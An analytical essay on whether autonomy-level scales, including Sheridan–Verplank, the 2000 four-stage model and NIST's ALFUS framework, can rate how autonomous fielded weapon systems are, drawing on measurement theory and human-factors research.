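# Autonomy level scales as measures of fielded weapon systems

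## What a weapon does and what an autonomy scale would have to measure

An autonomy level scale is a set of grades or categories that describe how much of its work a machine does without a person deciding or acting. Perhaps the best known came from two Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers studying remotely operated undersea vehicles in 1978. Later scales cover aircraft, ground robots and unmanned vehicles in general. Most began as design aids, meant to help teams think about which jobs to give the computer and which to leave to the operator. That is a different task from surveying the weapons that armed forces already own and rating their autonomy.

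Several groups have reason to want autonomy measured. Defence ministries are reorganising around unmanned weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the new command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The milestones it lists concern career fields, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, not any measure of autonomy. Negotiators in Geneva have spent a decade on which weapons a treaty should cover. In November 2026, they gave themselves two more years without binding commitments, as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. AI risk researchers are interested in how much of a whole arsenal could act on software output without a person first consenting.

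Specialists disagree about whether autonomy levels are useful. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that defining them was a waste of time and money, according to Boulanin's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2016). In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) found that different writers' levels rarely match up, and advised against searching for a unified set. Yet in October 2026 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in CFR's *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that people should stop asking whether a weapon is autonomous and ask how autonomous it is. The two positions are compatible, since autonomy can come in degrees that don't all fit on a single scale. But answering "how autonomous?" requires a measurement, and therefore a clear account of what is being measured.

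### One attack from launch to impact

Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft too distant to see. The fighter's radar detects an object and a computer gives its probable identity, but the pilot gets no picture of it. The pilot weighs the computer's report against the object's height and speed, the radio signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, and the general situation, then decides whether to attack this aircraft or this group of aircraft. Some missiles receive data on the particular target before launch. Others fly to a point in the sky, switch on a seeker there, and steer towards whatever in the seeker's view fits their parameters. The pilot cannot control or recall the missile after launch.

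That attack involves at least three functions. Navigation means getting the weapon to its target, and the missile does all of it after launch. Target selection means determining which object the weapon will attack, and the pilot does that. Engagement means committing force against the selected target, for example by firing or by diving on it. Here the pilot does it by launching the missile, but a rater who placed engagement in the last second of flight would say that the missile does it, so a scale has to specify when engagement occurs. A single grade for the whole weapon would hide either the fully automatic navigation or the pilot's control over target selection, and a middle grade would not accurately describe any of the functions.

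A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars. Whoever launches it knows the area and the class of target, but not which radar it will hit. The Harpy and the homing missile both steer themselves in flight, but they differ in target selection, and that one function makes them very different weapons. Most of the public argument about autonomous weapons is about this difference.

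Dividing what a weapon does into navigation, target selection and engagement is a simplification. Scharre and Horowitz also list tracking, identifying and prioritising targets, the timing of the shot and the detonation, and the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) separates identification from selection. Boulanin sorts a weapon's functions into five areas: mobility, health management (such as fault detection or recharging), cooperation with other machines and people, battlefield intelligence, and the use of force. Navigation falls under mobility, while target selection and engagement fall under the use of force, the area that most worries lawyers and diplomats. Rating the three separately at least distinguishes the functions that people most often confuse.

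### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the extent to which a system carries out a function without a person deciding or acting. Some engineers use "automatic" for simple mechanical responses such as a trip wire, "automated" for systems that follow more elaborate rules, and "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves in ways that are not obvious from their code. Boulanin reports that experts dispute these boundaries and that it has proved hard in practice to determine which category a system belongs to.

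Homing missiles are labelled inconsistently. Lipton (2023), in the *New York Times*, described the AIM-120, an American radar-guided air-to-air missile, as an early step towards autonomous weapons, and cited Scharre's phrase for such missiles, "limited autonomy". An article from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, puts traditional homing munitions among automatic weapons, which it distinguishes from autonomous ones. The disagreement is over whether "autonomous" should refer to a machine's independence from people or to its sophistication, not over what the missile does. The two properties can differ completely. A landmine is about as simple as a weapon can be, but once armed it needs nobody's permission to explode, so it would sit at the bottom of a scale of sophistication and at the top of a scale of independence.

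The loop terms describe only independence. A person is in the loop if that person must approve each attack, on the loop if the person can stop an attack but need not approve it, and out of the loop if the person can do neither. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category and "on the loop" to its "operator-supervised" one. The homing missile counts as in the loop because a person chose what it would hit, even though the pilot cannot recall it. Scharre and Horowitz classify the Harpy as having the human out of the loop.

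On-the-loop weapons are mostly defensive. Systems such as the ship-based Aegis and the land-based Patriot have modes in which they fire at incoming missiles by preset rules while an operator watches, and in 2015 at least 30 countries had or were developing such systems. The operator's veto is weaker than the term "on the loop" suggests. Scharre and Horowitz concede that engagements can be too quick for anyone to prevent a mistaken one, so the operator can only stop the system from firing again. The three terms leave unclear whether a person with two seconds to react is on the loop or out of it. They also mean little without a specified function, since the pilot with the homing missile is in the loop for target selection and out of it for navigation after launch.

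### Four things a rating could describe

Even when the function and the terms are fixed, the rater could be rating a weapon's capability (what it can do), its configuration (how a particular unit has set it up), its authorisation (what its operators have permission to let it do) or its use (what it did on a given occasion).

The rating of Anduril's Altius drones depends on what the scale measures. According to Just Security, the drones can carry out the entire mission cycle by themselves, so a rating based on capability alone would put the person out of the loop. The company has marketed them with an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. The Just Security article attributes the operator's final call to both system design and standard operating procedure, so it is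 hard for outsiders to separate configuration from authorisation. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, had a smaller gap between capability and use. They could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but operators still mostly flew them by hand until the final dive.

Use is the hardest to establish. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones engaging retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that reading and says a human operator performs the Kargu-2's precision strikes. Inspecting a Kargu-2 can't settle the disagreement, because it is about what happened on particular days. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, recounts a case near Bakhmut in which a swarm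 of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The claim that AI identified the targets comes from a Ukrainian drone maker, which has an obvious interest in the story. Even if the claim is true, it supports a rating of that one attack and is much weaker evidence of how crews ordinarily use those drones.

Authorisation can be hard to rate even when governments publish their policies, because officials can misstate them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that officials often cite an American rule requiring a human in the loop, and that no such rule exists. A rater who believed them would give the whole American arsenal too low a rating.

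Even with a simple homing weapon, whether a person selects the target depends on how the weapon is used as well as on its hardware. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. It would have homed on any ship its microphones picked up. A person selected the target only because submariners found a ship before firing at it. Similarly, pilots firing missiles that switch on their seekers in mid-flight have procedures to ensure that only the intended aircraft are in view when the seeker switches on. Scharre and Horowitz infer that one has to examine doctrine and procedures along with technical specifications, which seems right, and which makes a census much more work.

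The wording of a definition can influence the choice without anyone noticing. The provisional wording in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) covers a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. Read literally, "can" makes this a test of capability. The Pentagon's definition also uses "can", but Just Security takes the word there to mean able and authorised.

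### What kind of number a level is

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens divided scales into four kinds, which determine what arithmetic can be done with their ratings. A nominal scale only names categories. Satellite guidance, laser guidance and star-matching, for example, are different ways to steer a weapon, and none ranks above another. An ordinal scale gives an order but not equal distances. "In the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" form an ordinal scale because each step leaves the person with less power over the attack, but the two steps need not be the same size. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as a missile's range in kilometres, has equal steps and a real zero, so one missile's range can be twice another's.

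Nearly every autonomy scale is ordinal at best, and averages of ordinal ratings can mislead badly because they depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. If Force A has two weapons with a person on the loop, and Force B has one with a person in the loop and one with the person out of it, then numbering in, on and out of the loop as 1, 2 and 3 gives both forces an average of 2. Numbering them 1, 2 and 10 keeps the same order, but Force A still averages 2 while Force B averages 5.5. With 1, 9 and 10, Force A averages 9 and Force B 5.5. A count of the weapons at each position is the same under any numbering that keeps the positions distinct, and it shows that half of Force B's weapons have the person out of the loop and none of Force A's do.

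Some quantities related to autonomy have a true zero, so one can add and divide them. The GGE on LAWS text, for example, proposes limits on how long a weapon may operate, over how large an area, and how many engagements it may undertake autonomously. But these quantities measure the scope a weapon has to act, so a drone with an hour to search is not twice as autonomous as one with thirty minutes.

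In measurement theory, reliability is the degree to which independent raters give the same system the same rating, and validity is the degree to which a rating reflects the property it is meant to measure. A scale can easily be reliable without being valid. If raters graded each weapon by whether the maker's brochure contains the word "autonomous", they would agree almost perfectly, but their grades would reflect how the weapon is advertised. (Just Security notes that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.) A scale meant to measure independence from people also measures the wrong property, though less obviously, if it gives credit for clever software. A scale cannot be valid without being reliable, because when two raters using the same sense of autonomy give the same weapon different grades, at least one grade is wrong.

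### The tests

A scale that is to serve as a measure of weapons in service has to answer six questions.

1. Does it cover weapons at all? A scale for unmanned vehicles may grade how a machine drives or flies and have no grade for what it attacks.
2. Does it rate each function? Without separate ratings, the homing missile and the Harpy can come out level on the strength of how they fly.
3. Do its levels have boundaries that someone could observe? Boulanin calls autonomy a diffuse technology that does not lend itself to tracking or measurement, because it depends mostly on software. Two drones that look identical on the runway can belong at different levels.
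4. Would independent raters agree? They need the same evidence, and they need to know whether they are rating capability, configuration, authorisation or use.
5. Can one compare ratings over time? An older article on Just Security held that weapons were certainly growing more sophisticated, but saw no clear trend towards taking people out of the loop for selecting targets, partly because militaries want communications links with their munitions. A scale that mixed sophistication with independence would have recorded a rise either way.
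6. Can one add the ratings up across a force? That takes a suitable kind of scale, and also a decision about what to count as one weapon. If software joins many sensors and weapons and assigns the targets, much of the autonomy may lie in that software, and a sum over the individual drones would miss it.

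## The Sheridan–Verplank ten levels and the later version by function

The best-known autonomy scale comes from research on undersea teleoperators, which are machines that a person controls from a distance. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a person could operate an underwater vehicle's sensors and mechanical arms remotely, for tasks such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. The US Navy funded the work.

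In 1978 nobody could build a robot that did such jobs entirely by itself, and Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank expected more from adding a modest amount of computing to machines that people already controlled. In this arrangement, which they called supervisory control, a computer runs the machine for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and can reprogram it or take over. A student in their laboratory was building a system that let the operator teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, start the routine with one button, and regain control by pulling on the control stick. The designer of such a machine has to decide which steps the computer will take alone and which will wait for the operator. The ten levels list the options for a single step.

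### The 1978 and 2000 wordings

Most people who cite the scale use the wording from a later article, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The two versions are broadly similar but differ in several rows.

| Level | 1978 version | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to the point of handing the job to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
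| 2 | The computer helps to work out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps to work out the options and suggests one | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
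| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a restricted time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
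| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides that the person should know | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

The differences between the 1978 and 2000 versions are large enough to change a rating. Software that lists the options and recommends one is at level 3 in the 1978 version and level 4 in the 2000 version, so two careful raters using different versions of "the Sheridan–Verplank scale" would disagree about it. At level 1 in the 1978 version, the person makes every decision and the computer then carries out the job. A gunner who picks a target and leaves the aiming to a computer fits that description, but does not fit level 1 in the 2000 version, where the computer gives no help.

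For weapons, the most important change is to level 6. The 1978 definition gave the operator plenty of time to stop the computer, so it included an effective veto. The 2000 definition gives the operator a restricted time, which could be two minutes or two seconds. An air-defence operator with two seconds to react is at level 6 in the later version but has no obvious place below level 7 in the earlier one.

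### One decision to fire

Suppose a crew is defending an airfield with a gun, and eight unidentified objects appear on its radar. The decision is which of them, if any, to shoot at. At level 1 of the 2000 version, the crew chooses without help. At level 2 the computer lists every object the gun can reach, at level 3 it narrows the list to the two or three that look most dangerous, and at level 4 it suggests one. At all three levels the crew still has to choose and fire. At level 5 the computer suggests one object and fires if an operator presses a button to approve. At level 6 it suggests one, counts down ten seconds and fires unless the operator cancels. At level 7 the computer fires and then displays a record of what it shot at. At level 8 the record appears only if the operator calls it up, and at level 9 only if the software classes the event as important enough. At level 10 the computer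 chooses and fires without any involvement from the crew.

The gun, the radar and nearly all the software could be identical at levels 5 and 6, but if the operator does nothing, the gun holds its fire at level 5 and shoots at level 6. The operator might fail to act because they are distracted, swamped with alerts or cut off by a broken data link. Going from level 5 to level 6 moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop. A crew might make that change with a setting, so a level often describes how a unit has configured a weapon and gives little information about what the weapon can do.

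At levels 7 to 10, nobody has a chance to stop the shot, so the person is out of the loop for that shot. The levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. A crew that learns immediately that its gun has hit a friendly aircraft can switch the gun off before it fires again. But the report comes too late to protect the first aircraft, and a munition that destroys itself in the attack has no second shot to prevent. In the 1978 version, level 10 differs more substantially, because the computer also decides whether a job such as shooting down attackers needs doing. At levels 7 to 9, someone has already given it that job. The 2000 wording makes this distinction less clear.

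Of the ten levels, five have the person in the loop, one has the person on the loop and four have the person out of it. A scale designed to record who controls an attack would hardly need five levels for weapons that wait for a person and only one for weapons that fire unless someone objects. The levels that concern reporting also only suit machines that can report. An ordinary landmine can't, so it ends up at level 10 more or less by default, alongside any sophisticated system that a rater would place there.

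### Four stages instead of one

In the 2000 article, Parasuraman and colleagues reworded the table and also divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting), allowing a machine a different level at each. They offered the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, so it was a design aid like its predecessor. The article's ten levels apply only to the third stage. Their heading, which MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces, restricts them to "decision and action selection".

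In the later version, the pilot's attack with a homing missile gets four separate ratings, one for each stage. Acquiring information rates high because the radar does it, and analysis rates somewhere in the middle because a computer proposes an identity and the pilot checks it. The pilot alone makes the decision. Acting rates high again because the missile guides itself after launch.

The four stages are not the same as navigation, target selection and engagement, however. Each of those functions passes through all four stages in turn:

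| Function | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Read position and terrain | Work out how far off course the weapon is | Choose a route | Steer |
| Target selection | Detect objects | Identify them | Choose one | Lock on to it |
| Engagement | Keep track of the chosen target | Judge whether an attack is still possible and lawful | Fire or hold | Launch, shoot or dive |

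Navigation is the hardest function to map onto the stages of the 2000 model. A rater who equates it with the action stage, because steering is an action, will miss the choice of route, and one who rates the whole weapon by stages will mix steering decisions with decisions about whom to attack. Target selection fits better, but it includes detection and identification as well as the choice of target. If software sorts objects into "tank" and "truck" and shows the operator only the resulting icons, an operator who clicks on a tank makes the decision but relies on the machine for almost everything that went into it. A rater can record this with the 2000 model, as a high level of automation for analysis and a low level for decision, but not with the 1978 table. Engagement involves a decision as well as an action, since someone or something has to choose whether to fire after the target is known.

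A full rating would therefore have twelve cells. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns two of them, the choice of a target and the choice to fire. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on how operators keep track of automated systems, draws a similar grid for automated systems in general, with functions such as guidance, object recognition and targeting along one side and degrees of autonomy along the other. She adds that the level for a given task can shift over time as needs change. Each cell would then also need a date or a set of conditions, which is realistic but makes a rating laborious to produce.

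### Whether levels predict anything

A level would do more than describe a system if it predicted how well people and machines perform together. Psychologists have tested this repeatedly, mostly in laboratories. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty people run a simulated control task in which the computer took over different combinations of four jobs: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The automation failed several times, and participants had to cope.

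People performed best when the computer carried out the chosen option, but only while it worked. After a failure, they recovered worse than people who had been carrying out the options themselves. Having the computer select the option lowered workload and improved situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what was going on) but barely improved performance. When people and the computer shared the job of generating options, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. This result is the hardest to reconcile with a simple ladder, because if the effects of automation increased steadily with its level, performance with sharing should have fallen between the two.

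*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports another experiment, which dealt with weapons directly. It compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot kept final control over the weapon's release. Tracking errors were higher under manual control than under either kind of automation, and pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. The study recommends leaving the final release to the pilot on performance grounds alone. This is some evidence that the boundary between levels 5 and 6 matters for operators' behavior as well as for the law, though it comes from a single experiment.

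The main attempt to pool such results is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It found that more automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who include three of the meta-analysis's four authors, later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation).

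The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment from less to more automated, counting both a higher level and a later stage as more automation. It calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rank orders that runs from −1 to +1, and averaged it across experiments. The average was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance when people had to take the task back after a breakdown (nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29, 11 experiments), as did self-reported workload (−0.24, 12 experiments), although the workload result just missed the usual threshold of statistical significance.

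The effects were much stronger in the six experiments whose systems lay on either side of the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects actions. The average for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the average for taking the task back fell to −0.90. That last figure comes from six experiments at most, so it deserves caution. If it holds, operators lose their ability to recover at a lower level of automation than the one that separates a person in the loop from a person on the loop. A computer that only recommends which object to shoot at has already begun to select actions, at level 4 or lower. A military could therefore keep a person in the loop for every attack and still have operators who would struggle if the software failed.

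The ranking method cannot order every pair of systems, and this limit matters more for weapons than it did for the experiments. For example, one air-defence system might identify every object automatically and leave the choice of target to the crew, while another leaves identification to the crew and gives modest help with the choice. The first has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage, and the second has a lower level at a later stage. According to the meta-analysis, such a pair can be ranked only if stages and levels both have proper units, and its authors doubted that anyone had managed this or could. None of the 18 experiments included such a comparison. Real weapons combine stages and levels in whatever ways engineers and buyers found useful, so a survey of them would probably often include pairs that cannot be ranked even on an ordinal scale.

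### Students and professionals

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the control rooms of nuclear power plants, objected that only four of the 18 experiments had used participants other than students. They made this point in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to a paper by David Kaber. The four experiments show no consistent pattern. The correlation was zero on all six measures for air traffic controllers, +1 for routine performance among airline pilots in a full simulator, −0.82 for military personnel working outside their specialism, and zero for another group of serving personnel. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may yield useful predictions for simple tasks, but deny that anyone has shown this for complex work.

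They then published a study of licensed nuclear operators who ran test procedures for a plant's pressure relief system with varying amounts of computer support. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling faults, and their situation awareness improved. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The fault was a plant valve that failed to close, and the support software kept working, so nobody had to recover from an automation failure. The study also did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. Its situation awareness test asked operators which readings were important, but they needed to know what the readings were. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

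The objection about the valve seems the best of these, since the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation fails. It also depends on what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson have since argued for a broader definition that includes cases where the software works as designed but a faulty sensor gives it wrong data. For a weapon that picks targets from sensor data, that kind of failure is at least as worrying as a software crash. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in realistic settings, and that its relevance there remains open.

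Later research on driving has not shown that higher levels of automation reliably reduce workload either. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement*, analysed 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between partly automated and manual driving.

This evidence has little bearing on weapons that leave no task for a person to take back. Once a munition can no longer be recalled, its operator's ability to cope with a breakdown makes no difference. The experiments are most relevant to air defences and to drones with a live data link, where someone is supposed to notice mistakes.

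### The dispute over levels

A more basic objection is that levels divide the work between person and machine as if each share could be understood separately. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and colleagues have long argued that designers should start from how people and machines depend on each other. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, apply the objection to the levels for self-driving cars. At level 2 of that scale, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises at all times and takes over whenever necessary. The driver is left with whatever the engineers could not automate, which is largely prolonged monitoring. People do this badly, so a driver who is nominally supervising can stop doing so in practice.

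The same thing could happen to the crew at the airfield. One operator might examine a video image of each object and reject a third of the computer's proposals. Another might see only a symbol on a screen and approve every proposal within a second. Both are at level 5, because the gun fires only after the operator presses a button. The level correctly records that a person can withhold approval, but not whether that person has the information, time and training to know when to do so, which depend largely on how the machine presents its findings.

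Kaber, who had worked with Endsley on the 1999 experiment, took a position between the two camps. His paper opened a 2018 special issue on the subject, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes as a debate about whether research was keeping up with automated vehicles. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepted that the experiments conflicted and that existing models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems, but he found levels useful and saw no reason to discard them before someone had a replacement. He wanted more detail instead, and in a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), he called for descriptions of how people actually respond at each level, as the basis for finer frameworks.

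The replies to Kaber differed in how far they defended levels of automation. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. According to Canellas and Haga, Sheridan wrote that his levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and gave the American categories for automated cars as an example of levels that do not suit their context. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that 65 years of imprecise predictions, counting from the earliest attempts to divide tasks between people and machines, was long enough to suspect the concept itself.

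They also had evidence from a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had first defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy and then dropped it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that don't fit a ranking from low to high. Weapons have the same problem, since navigation can be fully automatic while target selection is manual. Giving each function its own level would solve this, but Jamieson and Skraaning worry that with several hierarchies at once, researchers would end up describing each situation individually and lose the general predictions that designers want. That loss would be serious for a theory of design, but it matters much less for a survey of existing weapons, which is meant to describe each weapon accurately.

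A survey needs levels that an outsider can check, and the car industry's experience is discouraging. Canellas and Haga quote the engineering standard for driving automation, under which levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. Nothing in the Sheridan–Verplank table prevents a weapons maker from assigning a level the same way. To verify a claim of level 5, an inspector would have to find out what the weapon does when nobody presses the button, and whether the crew can change that.

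## The NIST framework: mission, environment and human independence

In July 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited government agencies that were building or buying robots to a meeting to work out a common definition of an autonomy level. Too many scales already existed: the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Army Science Board each had one, and several Army offices had their own for ground robots. The resulting working group produced Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). The group set out to build a measuring instrument, with metrics and a scoring procedure, whereas Sheridan and Verplank had written their table as a design aid.

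The Army needed the framework quickly because it was planning Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles that included many robots, and had to tell contractors how autonomous those robots should be. NIST's *Meeting Report for the First Federal Agencies Ad Hoc Working Group Meeting* (2003) records a decision to deliver a first version that autumn, in time for the next edition of the programme's requirements document.

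### From one level to three axes

Participants disagreed about whether to use numbers. Some preferred named modes because numbers suggest equal steps. Others replied that soldiers relate to numbers better. They settled on a simple scale up to 10 for commanders and executives, supported by more detail for engineers.

The detailed part needed more than one dimension. The group's standard illustration was a washing machine, which finishes a wash cycle without help, so a scale that recorded only human involvement would place it near the top. The participants thought that a level should also reflect how hard the task is and how well the machine adapts to its surroundings. A robot can also be better at one job than another. In a hypothetical example from the meeting, a vehicle is at level 5 for mobility, level 3 for reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition, and level 4 for communication.

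Doug Gage of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, suggested a vector, or list of separate numbers. One proposal for its dimensions was task complexity, adaptability to the environment and human interaction. Another was mobility, control and behaviour, which would have been closer to a separate rating for each function. The group built its axes on the first proposal. However, according to NIST's *Fourth Workshop for the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* (2004), the members agreed on a three-column table in which a user could rate both a system and its major functions from all three perspectives.

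After 17 workshops, the group published a manual, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007). The framework's three axes are mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence.

Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks and decisions, collaboration with other vehicles, planning during the mission, and constraints such as rules of engagement. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, jamming and enemy action. One proposed measure of environmental complexity is the number of moves available to a robot divided by the number of correct ones. This ratio is 1 in the middle of a flat, empty field, where every move is correct, and infinite where no move is correct.

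Human independence describes how little the system relies on its operator. Its metrics include the share of the mission during which an operator interacts with the machine, the share of the plan that people prepared in advance, and the operator's workload. Another metric is the kind of instruction the operator gives, from assigning a whole mission to moving individual actuators. The group originally called this axis "human–robot interaction", then reversed it so that higher scores would mean more autonomy on all three axes. It also came to use "level of autonomy" only for this axis, and called the combination of all three "contextual autonomous capability".

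The washing-machine objection is much more useful to a buyer who wants to know what a robot can accomplish than to someone asking who controls an attack. A landmine is as simple as a washing machine, but its independence still matters. ALFUS can accommodate this because Huang and colleagues allow users to rate human independence on its own. But they also describe a system as more independent the more it can sense, analyse and plan, and the more complex its plans are, so the human-independence rating still partly reflects sophistication, which it was supposed to exclude.

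### From task scores to a mission score

To rate a system, a user chooses and weights the metrics that apply, then breaks the mission into smaller and smaller tasks until they are simple enough to score. The user scores each of the smallest tasks on each metric and takes a weighted average to get the task's score. Weighted averages of these task scores give scores for larger tasks and finally for the mission. The user does this once for each axis.

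The manual's worked example is a route reconnaissance mission. One of its small tasks is to move to a standoff position, which scores 6 on one mission complexity metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The calculation is:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 15.6 / 2 = 7.8

The 2 is the number of metrics. A weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights, which gives a lower result:

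(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / (1 + 1.2) = 15.6 / 2.2 ≈ 7.1

The manual's method can produce scores above the scale's maximum of 10. If the task had scored 10 on both metrics, the result would have been 11. Dividing by the number of metrics works only when the weights average 1, as 0.8 and 1.2 do. Huang and colleagues ask elsewhere in the manual whether weights should add up to a fixed number, but do not answer. Until guidelines exist, they recommend a weight of 1 for metrics that apply and 0 for those that don't. This would avoid the problem if the user also left the irrelevant metrics out of the count, but the manual's own example does not follow the recommendation.

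Even if the arithmetic were correct, averaging might not be the right way to combine the metrics. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a briefing by the project's leader, Hui-Min Huang, compares three methods for the mission complexity axis. Adding up the metrics is simple, but a system could reach level 7 with very high scores on some metrics and a very poor one for delay, which may not be what the buyer wanted. Taking the lowest score gives more assurance but makes systems more expensive to develop. A hybrid would average the metrics within each of four groups (observing, orienting, deciding and acting) and then take the lowest group average.

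The choice matters a great deal for weapons. Suppose a drone's patrol consists of five tasks: taking off, flying a route, searching, attacking and returning. The drone scores 10 for human independence on every task except attacking, which needs an operator's approval and scores 4, so its average is 8.8. If the unit drops the approval step and attacking also scores 10, the average rises by only 1.2 points, to 10, even though this is a major change to the weapon.

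The size of that change also depends on how the rater divides up the flying. If the rater splits the other four tasks into fifteen smaller ones, for the same drone and operator, the average with the approval step is 154 / 16, or about 9.6, and removing the step adds only 0.4. Contractors on Future Combat Systems encountered this problem when they built a scoring spreadsheet. *ALFUS Workshop #7 Summary* (Hui H., 2004) reports that they asked for task breakdowns to be as standardised as possible, because there could be many ways to do one. Taking the lowest score would solve the problem in this example, since the attack scores 4 however finely the rater divides the rest. A rater could also give the attack a very large weight, but would have to decide how large.

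### Thirty seconds in an eight-hour patrol

The manual also has a quicker method. A reference table summarises the metrics at several points on the scale, and users define their own levels with its help. These are its descriptions for human independence:

| Reference level | The operator's part | Share of time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost none, and the machine itself negotiates with the appropriate people | Approaching zero |
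| 7 | Provides strategic goals and receives information from the machine | 6–35% |
| 4 | Approves decisions and provides tactical goals | 36–65% |
| 1 | Makes the decisions and provides waypoints | 66–95% |
| 0 | Controls the machine remotely | Not specified |

An armed drone might patrol for eight hours, flying and searching without help, then find a vehicle and propose an attack. An operator looks at the image for 30 seconds and approves the strike. The operator has interacted with the drone for about 0.1% of the mission, which puts it near level 10. But a person approved the decision to attack, which puts it near level 4. To fall within the time band for level 4, the operator would have needed to interact with the drone for between about two hours 53 minutes and five hours 12 minutes.

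The table's time bands and descriptions of the operator's part can fit together for a ground robot that repeatedly requests help as it drives, but they conflict when the important decision is rare and brief. Military users at the seventh workshop, in October 2004, expected people to interact with even the most autonomous systems 5% to 10% of the time, according to Hui H. On an eight-hour patrol, 5% is 24 minutes. By that standard, the drone is more autonomous than any system those users had in mind, even though it can't attack without permission.

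If the drone could attack without the operator's approval, the operator's share of the time would fall from 0.1% to zero. The time metric therefore hardly distinguishes a weapon with a person in the loop from one with the person out of it. The metric can also understate autonomy. Huang and colleagues suggest that interaction time might include time spent monitoring. If it does, a drone that chose and attacked targets alone would rate at the bottom of the scale if its operator watched a video feed for the whole patrol but could not stop it.

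The full set of metrics is somewhat better because one of them ranks how a machine communicates with people, and asking the operator for approval is the fourth-highest of its seven grades. But the framework then averages that grade with the time metric and several others, so the final score depends on the weights.

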